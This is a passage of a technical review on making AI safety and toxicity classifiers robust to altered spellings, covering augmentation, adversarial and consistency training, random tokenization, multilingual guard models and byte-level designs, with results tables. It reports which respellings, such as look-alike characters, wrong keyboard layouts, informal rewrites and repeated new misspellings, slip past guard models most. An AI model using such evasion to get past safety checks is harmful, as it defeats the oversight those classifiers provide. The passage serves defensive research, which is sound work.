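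A fair comparison holds the false-positive rate constant. In this example, the operator would raise the "either" rule's threshold until it flagged no more than 120 harmless messages, then check whether it still caught more than 80 harmful ones. *NormDetect* (2026) takes a similar approach to detecting AI-generated text, combining a learned score with the score of the cleaned text under a limit on false positives. Clean-up alone did not improve detection of misspelled text, but the combined detector found about ten percentage points more of it.

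The classifier also has to handle both the original and the corrected message. *DeBERTa-ConPara* compares eight ways of training and running another detector of AI-generated text. On altered text, six of them lost less than 3.4 percentage points. The other two, which were trained on cleaned text but run on uncleaned text, lost 12.8 and 15.8 points. A safety classifier trained only on corrected messages could likewise give unreliable scores to the originals, which would undermine any rule that uses those scores.

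A system can also put the altered text and its correction into a single input. *ContiGuard* (2026) describes a toxicity detector that keeps the altered text and adds a language model's guess at the intended meaning. The detector can then learn when to rely on the guess, but it still can't classify the text until the language model has produced one.

If the original and corrected versions are scored separately, the classifier can process the original while the corrector is still working, so a message whose original scores high doesn't have to wait for the corrector. Other messages take about as long as they would if only the corrected version were scored. An operator could shorten this time by correcting only the messages that seem to need it, such as those in which an encoder like the one in Buaphet and colleagues' normalizer finds nonstandard words.

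## Training classifiers on altered spellings

Correcting a message's spelling before classification takes time and sometimes changes its meaning. The alternative is to train the classifier on nonstandard spellings so that it can label messages without correcting them. This usually works for the spellings in the training data. Testing whether it works for others requires held-out transformations, which are kinds of spelling change that appear in the test but not in training.

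### Augmentation and adversarial training

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training messages and gives each copy the label of its original. If *T* is the developer's list of changes, training minimizes

average over (*x*, *y*) and *t* ∈ *T* of *L*(*s*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)

Here *y* is the label of message *x*, *s* is the classifier's score, and the loss *L* is large when the score is wrong. The classifier directly learns only the spelling changes in *T*. *CERT-ED* (2024) cites a 2019 translation study that inserted, deleted, replaced and swapped letters in this way.

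Adversarial training uses the worst respelling of each message instead of an average one:

average over (*x*, *y*) of max over *x′* ∈ *A*(*x*) of *L*(*s*(*x′*), *y*)

As before, *A*(*x*) is the set of respellings available to an adversary. Developers would have to search again for the respelling the classifier handles worst each time the classifier changes, so they train on the worst one that a quick search finds. The method covers only respellings in *A*(*x*), and how well it covers them depends on how thoroughly the search explores the set.

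Some studies use the term for adding a fixed batch of altered messages to the training data. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) did this to train a BERT classifier for text-message spam. One version trained on altered copies of a tenth of the spam, covering all nine kinds of change in the test. Another trained on only two kinds, inserted characters and invisible characters. The table gives the percentage of spam messages each version classified correctly.

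| Change to the spam | No altered training text | Trained on two changes | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Invisible characters | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Deleted characters | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Altered spacing | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Reversed display order | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Look-alikes | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

The study concludes that training carries over almost perfectly to similar changes, such as deletions. But the classifier already handled about 95% of those without any altered training text, so there was little room to improve. On look-alikes, which were harder, training on other changes reduced the miss rate from 59% to 20%, and training on look-alikes themselves nearly eliminated misses.

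The added examples were all spam, so the classifier could have learned that odd characters mean spam. The version trained on all nine changes caught 97.9% of ordinary spam and 99.5% of spam with look-alikes. This small difference fits that explanation, and the test had no altered harmless messages that could rule it out. The false-positive rate on ordinary messages rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of messages are spam, the share of flags that are correct would fall from about 95% to 86%.

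### Penalizing different answers to two spellings

A consistency loss adds a penalty when the classifier scores two versions of a message differently:

*L*(*s*(*x*), *y*) + *λ* |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x′*)|

The weight *λ* sets how heavily inconsistent scores are penalized. If a message scores 0.62 in standard spelling and 0.44 after a respelling, the penalty is 0.18*λ*. This term needs no label, so a developer can also apply it to unlabeled messages. However, a classifier that gives every message the same score would incur no penalty from this term alone.

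Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six guard models for consistency on paraphrases of assistant replies, without human labels. For each group of *n* paraphrases they set one target *p̂* and minimized

(1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|

where *p*ᵢ is the model's probability that paraphrase *i* is safe. When the target was the group's mean, the models changed their verdicts less often but drifted toward calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos therefore lowered the target when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean, 0.58, would teach the model that all five are safe. The 25th percentile, 0.35, would teach it that they are unsafe.

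With this target, the average rate of changed verdicts fell by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by one to three percentage points in five of the six models. Results were mixed for styles not used in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Among replies that the larger Granite Guardian model had confidently rated safe, the share with at least one changed verdict rose from 18.9% to 26.9%, while the same share for the larger ShieldGemma model fell from 9.7% to 4.0%.

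The study tested changes in wording, so its results may not hold for respellings. A consistency loss for spelling would cover whatever pairs of spellings the developer supplies. The classifier's score for the standard spelling would probably be a better target than the group's average score, because if the classifier misclassifies most of the respellings, their scores would pull the average toward the wrong answer.

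### Random tokenization

Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, left the spelling alone and varied how the tokenizer splits it. During training, the tokenizer skips each available merge with a probability of about 0.1, choosing afresh at every step. In use, it splits text normally. For a classifier, the objective would be

average over (*x*, *y*) and random splits *v* of *x* of *L*(*s*(*v*), *y*)

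With a skipping probability of 0.1, the small tokenizer with the merges i+d, i+o, io+t and id+iot would keep "idiot" whole about 73% of the time and split it into "id", "i", "o", "t" 9% of the time. The classifier would then learn that these four pieces can form an insult. The respelling "idi0t" becomes "id", "i", "0", "t", which differs from that split in only one piece.

Provilkov and colleagues tested the method on translation. They misspelled about a tenth of the words by removing, inserting or replacing one character, and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. From English to German, misspellings lowered the score from 27.4 to 24.5 with ordinary training and from 28.0 to 26.0 with random splits. Across four tests, random splits reduced the drop by 28% to 44%, although the models had never trained on misspellings. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations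 for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also found that random splits made translation more robust. The idea also works with other tokenizers, including Unigram in Kudo's earlier method and WordPiece in *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022).

Steger, Li and colleagues (*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, 2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. Splitting the test text into tokens at random lowered the model's accuracy by 29.8% after ordinary training, but hardly at all after training on randomly split text. This is only indirect evidence about respelling, because the test kept every letter unchanged, and someone sending a message to a classifier can choose its characters but not its splits.

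Random tokenization should help most when a spelling change breaks up a word but leaves most of its letters in place. It gives a classifier no way to learn that a romanized word means the same as the same word in Bangla script. None of these studies applied it to a safety classifier.

### Training on three written forms of Bangla

*BanglaShield* includes its own classifier, a 237-million-parameter encoder that assigns one of the benchmark's four labels. The researchers trained one version on each of the three written forms of the same 7,172 prompts, and a fourth version on all three forms together. The table gives macro F1 across the four labels.

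| Test text | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Training on prompts in Bangla script carried over fairly well to code-mixed prompts, which keep most of their words in that script. It carried over poorly to romanized prompts, even though the encoder's pretraining had included pairs of native and romanized text. Adding code-mixed and romanized prompts to the training data did not reduce performance on Bangla script, so even this small encoder had enough capacity for all three forms. The classifier trained on all three also had three times as many training examples, which may explain part of its gain.

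The final classifier passed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in any form, far fewer than the existing guard models. Even the version trained only on Bangla script scored higher on romanized prompts than the six language models' average of 30.7. The classifier had an advantage, because the same rules produced its training and test labels. The harmless prompts were also easy, since it labeled all of the templated product complaints correctly in every form. It was less accurate on prompts from LinguaSafe, which includes all four labels, with 78.3% correct in Bangla script and 72.8% in romanized form.

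One translation model romanized both the training and the test prompts, so both sets follow the same spelling patterns. Real users might write "kemon acho" ("how are you") as "kmn acho" or "kemon aso". The score of 84.4 is therefore good evidence of how the classifier performs on that model's spellings, but not on everyday romanized Bangla. Górski and colleagues noted a similar limitation in their Polish test. Romanized messages typed by people would make a better test.

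*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* reports that in Korean, too, classifiers trained on both plain and disguised toxic text generally did better than those trained on only one kind. Training on lightly disguised text, with two changes per example, also helped with more heavily disguised text.

### Languages left out of training

A classifier can transfer much better to a new language written in its usual script. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a multilingual classifier on an encoder pretrained on 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similarly the encoder represented the translations. They then chose 13 languages with plenty of data, one or two from each cluster, and trained the classifier on machine translations of about 30,000 English examples.

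The larger of the two models averaged an F1 of 84.8 across 11 languages not used in this training, compared with 86.3 in English. It scored between 84 and 85 in Thai, Georgian and Sinhala, whose scripts none of the training languages use. Training directly on a language added little: a model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 on Sindhi, and one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. The encoder had probably learned these languages well enough in pretraining to represent a Thai sentence much like its English equivalent, but the pretraining data would have contained far fewer examples of any one informal spelling.

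These averages may overstate the transfer, because several of the six benchmarks contain mostly harmful requests, and a classifier can score well on those by flagging everything. The smaller model's F1 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 80.9 in English and 91.5 in Javanese, although it had never trained on Javanese. On Aegis, which also has harmless texts, its score was 84.2 in English and 80.2 in Javanese. The model may have flagged more Javanese text of every kind. The larger model averaged 85.2 on Aegis in English and 81.3 in the 11 languages, a wider gap than in its overall averages.

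The non-English test texts were also machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, whose texts were collected naturally, the larger model scored only 56.8. Bansal and Mishra did not test typos or romanized text, so their results do not show that a classifier can handle unfamiliar spellings in a language it can already classify.

### Eight kinds of altered text in Russian

Oblakov and colleagues give the most detailed account of training a guard model on altered text. They altered about 8% of the training examples for the model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, in one of eight ways: random capitals, inserted symbols, replaced symbols, invisible characters, letter-number swaps, transliteration into Latin letters, the wrong keyboard layout, and phonetic spelling. The altered examples included both harmful and harmless text, so that an odd spelling alone would not predict the label. In an earlier experiment,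 leaving altered replies out of training worsened results on seven of eight kinds of altered harmless text and did not improve detection of harm.

The test used five of these changes and three held-out ones.

| Russian requests | In training? | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| All lower case | no | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | no | 7.0% | 17.3% |
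| Informal rewrite | no | 30.7% | 10.7% |
| Random capitals | yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Inserted symbols | yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Replaced symbols | yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Latin letters | yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| *All altered requests* | | 12.3% | 13.9% |

On the 450 harmless requests that have an altered version, the model flagged 5.3% in clean form and 13.9% in altered form, about two and a half times as many. Comparing 13.9% with the overall clean rate of 1.6% overstates the effect of spelling, because the overall rate includes thousands of harmless requests that have no altered version. The model also missed three times as many harmful requests when their spelling was altered.

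Whether the model trained on a change does not by itself predict how well it handles that change. The model never trained on text in all lower case but handled it almost as well as clean text. Text typed in the wrong keyboard layout caused the most false positives, despite thousands of training examples. Full capitals resemble the random capitals used in training, but informal rewrites have no similarly close match in the training data and can change words as well as letters, which may be why they caused the most misses.

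Misses in the wrong layout fell from 67.5% to 12.5% after the team aligned its training and test rules and rebalanced the altered examples. The rebalancing was a compromise, because the build just before the release missed only 6.1% but flagged 35.8% of harmless requests in that layout.

The team then tried six more rounds of added training data and one change of training objective. Repeatedly, a drop in either misses on altered harmful requests or false positives on altered harmless ones came with a rise in the other. One round aimed at over-blocking reduced false positives in the wrong layout from 26.2% to 22.2%, but misses on altered harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the team did not adopt it. Adjusting the threshold barely improved overall accuracy.

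### More data or a larger model

All of these experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so Oblakov and colleagues could not tell whether the data or the model's size caused the trade-off. Their comparison with other guard models, from a separate run on the same Russian requests, gives some indication.

| Guard model | Parameters | Harmful missed, clean | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, altered |
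|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 9% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed far fewer altered requests than a Qwen3Guard model of the same size, with nearly the same false-positive rate. Training data can therefore reduce missed requests without adding many false positives, at least until the obvious gaps are filled. Part of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's advantage may come from its emphasis on Russian, and its developers also used this test set to guide their decisions.

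In both families, the 8-billion-parameter model missed fewer altered harmful requests and flagged fewer altered harmless ones than the smallest model. None of the six rounds of added data reduced both errors. But some of the larger models' improvement also appears in clean text. Altered spelling raised the miss rate by seven percentage points for both the smallest and the largest Qwen3Guard. For YuFeng-XGuard, it raised the rate by 19 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest.

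Larger models still need suitable training. Oblakov and colleagues considered using a 32-billion-parameter model to label training data for the small one, but it flagged 82.7% of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, compared with 25.3% for the small model on the same items. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) likewise found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. In adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example but needed more computation for the same gain.

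The most promising approach is therefore to train a larger model on text with varied spelling alterations, including both harmful and harmless examples. Researchers could test directly whether size helps by training models of several sizes on the same data and comparing how much harmful text each one misses at the same false-positive rate.

The kind of spelling change determines how much of the trade-off could disappear. Text typed in the wrong keyboard layout keeps nearly all its information, so a better model, or a simple program that converts the layout, could in principle remove most of those errors. Replacing letters with symbols destroys information. If "l\*\*er" could be "loser" or "lover", and the rest of the message doesn't show which, any classifier's decision could be either a miss or a false positive.

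## Byte-level and character-level classifiers

The guard models in those training experiments all receive subword tokens, so a new respelling can still be split into unfamiliar fragments. A character-level or byte-level model receives "idi0t" as five symbols, four of which are the same as in "idiot". In most tests, such models handle typos better than subword models, but they have little or no advantage with romanization or look-alike characters. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than safety classification.

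### Words, blocks and raw bytes

*CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri et al., 2020) replaces BERT's subword step with a small network that builds one representation for each word. The network looks up 16 numbers for each character and slides filters one to seven characters wide over the word. It keeps each filter's strongest response and combines these into the 768 numbers that BERT takes as input. The rest of BERT stays the same. A three-character filter responds to "idi" in "idi0t" exactly as it does in "idiot", and only the windows that contain the zero differ. The text must still be split into words first, so "stu pid" gets two representations.

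ByT5, the model behind the best normalizer in the 2021 competition, reads text as bytes without first splitting it into words, so its inputs are several times longer than those of a subword model.

Charformer shortens them. Tay, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Charformer*, let the model learn how to group bytes. At each position *i* it considers one block of each length *b* from one to four bytes, gives each block a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends the blocks:

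*x̂*ᵢ = Σ *P*(*b*, *i*) × *X*(*b*, *i*)

*X* is the block's representation and *P* is its weight. If "idi0t" begins the text, the candidate blocks at the zero are "0", "i0", "idi0", and "0t" plus the next character. The model then averages neighboring positions, which shortens the sequence to a half or a third of its length. Changing a letter shifts the weighted blend of blocks, whereas in a subword tokenizer it replaces one token with several others.

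### Patches and next-byte uncertainty

The Byte Latent Transformer, from Meta, groups bytes into patches of varying length. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, first train a small language model that predicts the next byte. Its uncertainty at position *i* is the entropy

*H*(*x*ᵢ) = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the probability it gives to byte *v* after reading everything before position *i*. If it expects "o" with probability 0.9 and "m" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If 16 bytes are equally likely, it is 4 bits. A new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In a second version, it starts wherever the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next. The first letter of a word is usually hard to predict and the last few are easy, so many patches resemble words.

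Here are invented entropies for the two spellings, with a threshold of 2 bits:

| Entropy before each character | 1st (i) | 2nd (d) | 3rd (i) | 4th (o or 0) | 5th (t) | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | idiot |
| "idi0t" | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | idi0, t |

The entropy at the fourth character is the same in both rows because the small model calculates it before receiving that character. After the zero, the model's prediction of the next character has high entropy, so a new patch starts at "t".

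The changed letter also alters how the model represents nearby bytes. The model adds to each byte's embedding the embeddings of the three- to eight-byte sequences that end at that byte. A changed byte in the middle of a long text belongs to 33 such sequences, so the change affects the embeddings of that byte and the seven after it, but not those of earlier bytes. A small encoder then combines the bytes of each patch, and a large transformer runs once per patch. The transformer runs twice for the respelled word and once for the standard spelling, so unusual text automatically receives more computation.

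Patch boundaries depend only on earlier bytes, so a patch model never has to revise them as more text arrives. A BPE tokenizer can split the beginning of a word differently once it receives the rest. Stable boundaries would suit a classifier that scores a reply as it streams.

### Tests on toxic comments

Tay and colleagues provide direct evidence from 2021, in two collections of English comments labeled for toxicity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

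| Model | Civil Comments | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| T5, subword tokens | 81.2 | 91.5 |
| T5, raw bytes | 82.8 | 93.2 |
| Charformer | 83.0 | 92.7 |
| Charformer, deeper encoder | 83.0 | 93.5 |

Raw bytes alone account for nearly all the gain, so the learned blocks mainly save computation. The comments contain whatever misspellings their writers used, and the researchers did not test altered copies. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the models missed less toxicity or raised fewer false alarms.

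Google put a byte-level classifier into service in December 2021. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a Charformer model for Google's toxicity-scoring service and compares it with subword models trained on the same labeled comments. The scores below are AUC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

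| Model | Parameters | Average of 12 languages | English | Romanized Hindi | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, subword, pretrained on comments | 235 million | 84.0 | 98.2 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| mT5 small, subword | 148 million | 87.8 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 86.6 |
| mT5 base, subword | 278 million | 90.6 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 87.3 |
| Charformer, small | 102 million | 91.0 | 97.7 | 95.4 | 87.6 |
| Charformer, large | 268 million | 91.9 | 97.7 | 96.8 | 90.2 |

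On romanized Hindi, the large Charformer and the mT5 model of similar size are practically tied, so byte input gave no clear benefit there. Charformer's lead on mixed-language comments is larger, but this may be partly because half of its pretraining text was online comments, while mT5 was pretrained on web pages.

Lees and colleagues also replaced letters in English comments with look-alike symbols or other readable substitutes, at rates from 10% to 50%. Every model got worse, and Charformer stayed ahead at every rate. After further training on comments with 30% of letters replaced, Charformer returned to its original AUC of 86.0. The small mT5, a subword model, reached 84.5, about two points below its score on clean text, so the training also recovered most of its loss, at least for substitutions included in the training.

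These results don't include a false-positive rate because AUC doesn't use a threshold. The closest evidence comes from a test with template sentences, where, for both the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the classifier ranked harmless sentences containing the word as more toxic than toxic sentences without it at least half the time.

In production, the large model had a median delay of about 200 milliseconds. In a load test, the small one took 45 milliseconds while handling 1,000 requests per second on a single processor. Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, without direct support for moving to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who relied on the service for measurement.

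No safety classifier published in 2025 or 2026 appears to take bytes or characters as input, so there are no detection, false-positive or speed figures to compare with those of Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard. A fair comparison would train a byte-level or character-level classifier and a subword classifier on the same data and allow each the same time per message, since an operator could use the time that subword tokens save to run a larger model.

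### Tests on general tasks

El Boukkouri and colleagues compared CharacterBERT with BERT on deciding whether one clinical sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On clean text, their F1 scores differed by less than one point. When 40% of the words in the test had a one-character error, CharacterBERT led by about 5 points. Training on misspelled text made both models more robust, and CharacterBERT kept an advantage.

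Pagnoni and colleagues ran a larger test in which three models, each with 8 billion parameters, chose the most plausible of four endings to a short text. Two of the models were trained on the same data, and the third, Llama 3.1, was trained on about 16 times as much.

| Text | Subword model, same data | Byte Latent Transformer | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
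| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Repeated characters | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| A tenth of characters missing | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Capitals with spaces between letters | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |

On altered text, the byte model beat its subword counterpart by an average of about 8 points and roughly matched Llama 3.1, which suggests that much more training data can make up for most of the disadvantage of subword tokens. Byte input helped least with missing characters, where the byte model lost 22 points and the subword model lost 25. This fits the earlier evidence that no input representation can recover missing letters.

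In January 2025, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues tested a design that resembles CharacterBERT but also generates text, in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*. It splits text at spaces, builds a representation of each word from its bytes, and passes these to a large model. They compared it with a subword model that needs the same amount of computation, at three sizes up to about 7 billion parameters, on tasks where the two did similarly well with clean text. When the question was in all capitals, the subword model lost three times as much accuracy as the word-based one. The word-based model also lost less when the researchers shuffled, replaced or deleted a tenth of the characters in each word. Given "The quick brwon", the word-based model continued with the familiar sentence about the fox, while the subword model produced "-out of the 1980s".

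Altıntaş and colleagues compared models that differ only in their tokenizers, including one with ByT5's byte input. Their results, given in the table as the share of accuracy lost, show where byte input helps.

| Change | ByT5 | Average of all fourteen | Best of the fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 4% | 11% | 4% (ByT5) |
| Spelling and grammar errors, other languages | 6% | 8% | 1% (TokenMonster) |
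| Typos and similar noise, English | 14% | 15% | 10% (TokenMonster) |
| Typos and similar noise, other languages | 18% | 21% | 18% (three tied) |
| Romanization and foreign keyboards | 30% | 31% | 23% (TokenMonster) |
| Missing or altered diacritics | 44% | 44% | 33% (TokenMonster) |
| Decorative Unicode characters | 53% | 53% | 11% (XGLM) |

Byte input clearly helped with English spelling errors but made little difference in the rows below the first. Overall, ByT5 lost 22%, compared with an average of 24%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the byte model learned from much less text, about 100 gigabytes compared with 471 for the model using Gemma 2's tokenizer. This difference probably doesn't explain its losses, because robustness changed little when the researchers trained four of the models on equal amounts of text.

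*Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) tested how well small English models carry out instructions such as inserting or swapping letters. After training on examples of these tasks, a pure byte model averaged 76.6%, the design closest to the Byte Latent Transformer 54.9%, and a subword model 39.7%. Grouping bytes early therefore seems to lose some knowledge of spelling. These results have limited bearing on classifiers, which need to recognize what a word means after someone else has swapped its letters, not swap letters themselves.

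Khadangi (2026), in *Going Deeper With Memories*, repeated the test with four endings on five byte-level models of about 100 million parameters. They scored between 28.6% and 30.3% on clean text and between 25.9% and 29.9% on altered text, where chance is 25%. Two did slightly better when characters were missing. The models had almost no accuracy to lose, so these scores are weak evidence of how robust they are. The comparison also includes no subword model.

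### Same letters, same meaning?

A model can have access to letters without learning that two spellings mean the same thing. Edman and Fraser cite a 2025 example in which ordinary language models scored nearly 100% on letter tasks in Amharic, which barely appeared in their training data. Their tokenizers probably had no merges for Amharic script and passed it on byte by byte. The models could rearrange the letters of words whose meanings they mostly hadn't learned. A byte-level classifier could similarly receive every letter of "stoopid" and still need examples to learn that it is an insult. Matching romanized Bangla to Bangla script is harder still, because the two share no bytes.

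In Tay and colleagues' tests, Charformer also transferred knowledge between languages less well than the subword model mT5. After training only on English, the best Charformer scored 67.8% on judging whether one sentence follows from another in other languages, compared with 75.4% for mT5. Part of the gap may be due to mT5 having four times as many parameters, but it still matters because many safety classifiers depend on this kind of transfer.

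Byte-level classifiers are particularly weak against look-alike characters. The Latin "a" is the single byte 61 in hexadecimal, while the Cyrillic "а" is the pair D0 B0, so the two share no bytes. The same is true of decorative letters and their plain versions. NFKC normalization would convert decorative letters to plain ones but leave the Cyrillic letter unchanged, so a byte-level classifier would still need a table of look-alikes.

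Nearly all the robustness tests above also use random changes. Byte models receive a different input for nearly every misspelling, and this property made the character-level classifier tested by Pruthi and colleagues easier to fool than the whole-word one. Byte models' good average scores on random typos may therefore overstate their resistance to someone who keeps trying new misspellings.

### The cost of bytes

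Edman and Fraser found subword models 2.8 to 3.6 times faster at inference than pure byte models with the same number of layers. Grouping bytes recovers part of this speed. Charformer still needs more computation than the subword T5 for the same amount of English text. With its strongest shortening, it needs as many operations for 1,024 bytes as T5 does for 512 tokens, which usually hold about twice as much text. The Byte Latent Transformer comes closer to matching subword models, with patches that average 4.5 bytes, compared with 4.4 for a Llama 3 token. With 8-byte patches, it would need slightly more than half as much computation as Llama 3.

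Text also takes more bytes in some scripts than in others, because UTF-8 needs three bytes for each Devanagari character. The GPT-2 figures from Regmi and colleagues imply about 18 bytes per Nepali word, roughly three times as many as in English. That gap is smaller than with GPT-2's own tokenizer, which uses nearly nine times as many tokens for a Nepali word as for an English one, but larger than with GPT-4o's, which uses about twice as many. Lees and colleagues pretrained their classifier on at most 512 bytes at a time. A classifier with that input limit would cover about 85 words of English and 28 of Nepali, so even in a short Nepali message, a harmful request could fall beyond the limit.

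### Text as an image

A model can also process a message as an image. A program renders the text and cuts the image into small squares, which the model processes much as it would tokens. A Cyrillic "а" then looks like a Latin one in most fonts, and a soft hyphen inside a word disappears. Phonetic spelling and romanization remain as unfamiliar to the model as before.

Recognizing text from images introduces new errors. "Modern" can look like "modem" in a tight font, and small accents are easy to miss. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Chinese text, using images improved results for one kind of disguise and worsened them for the other. The tests used general language models that had to transcribe the text before judging it, so a classifier trained on images might do better.

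A picture also leaves out invisible characters that the assistant may be able to interpret, so an operator would still have to check the underlying text for them.
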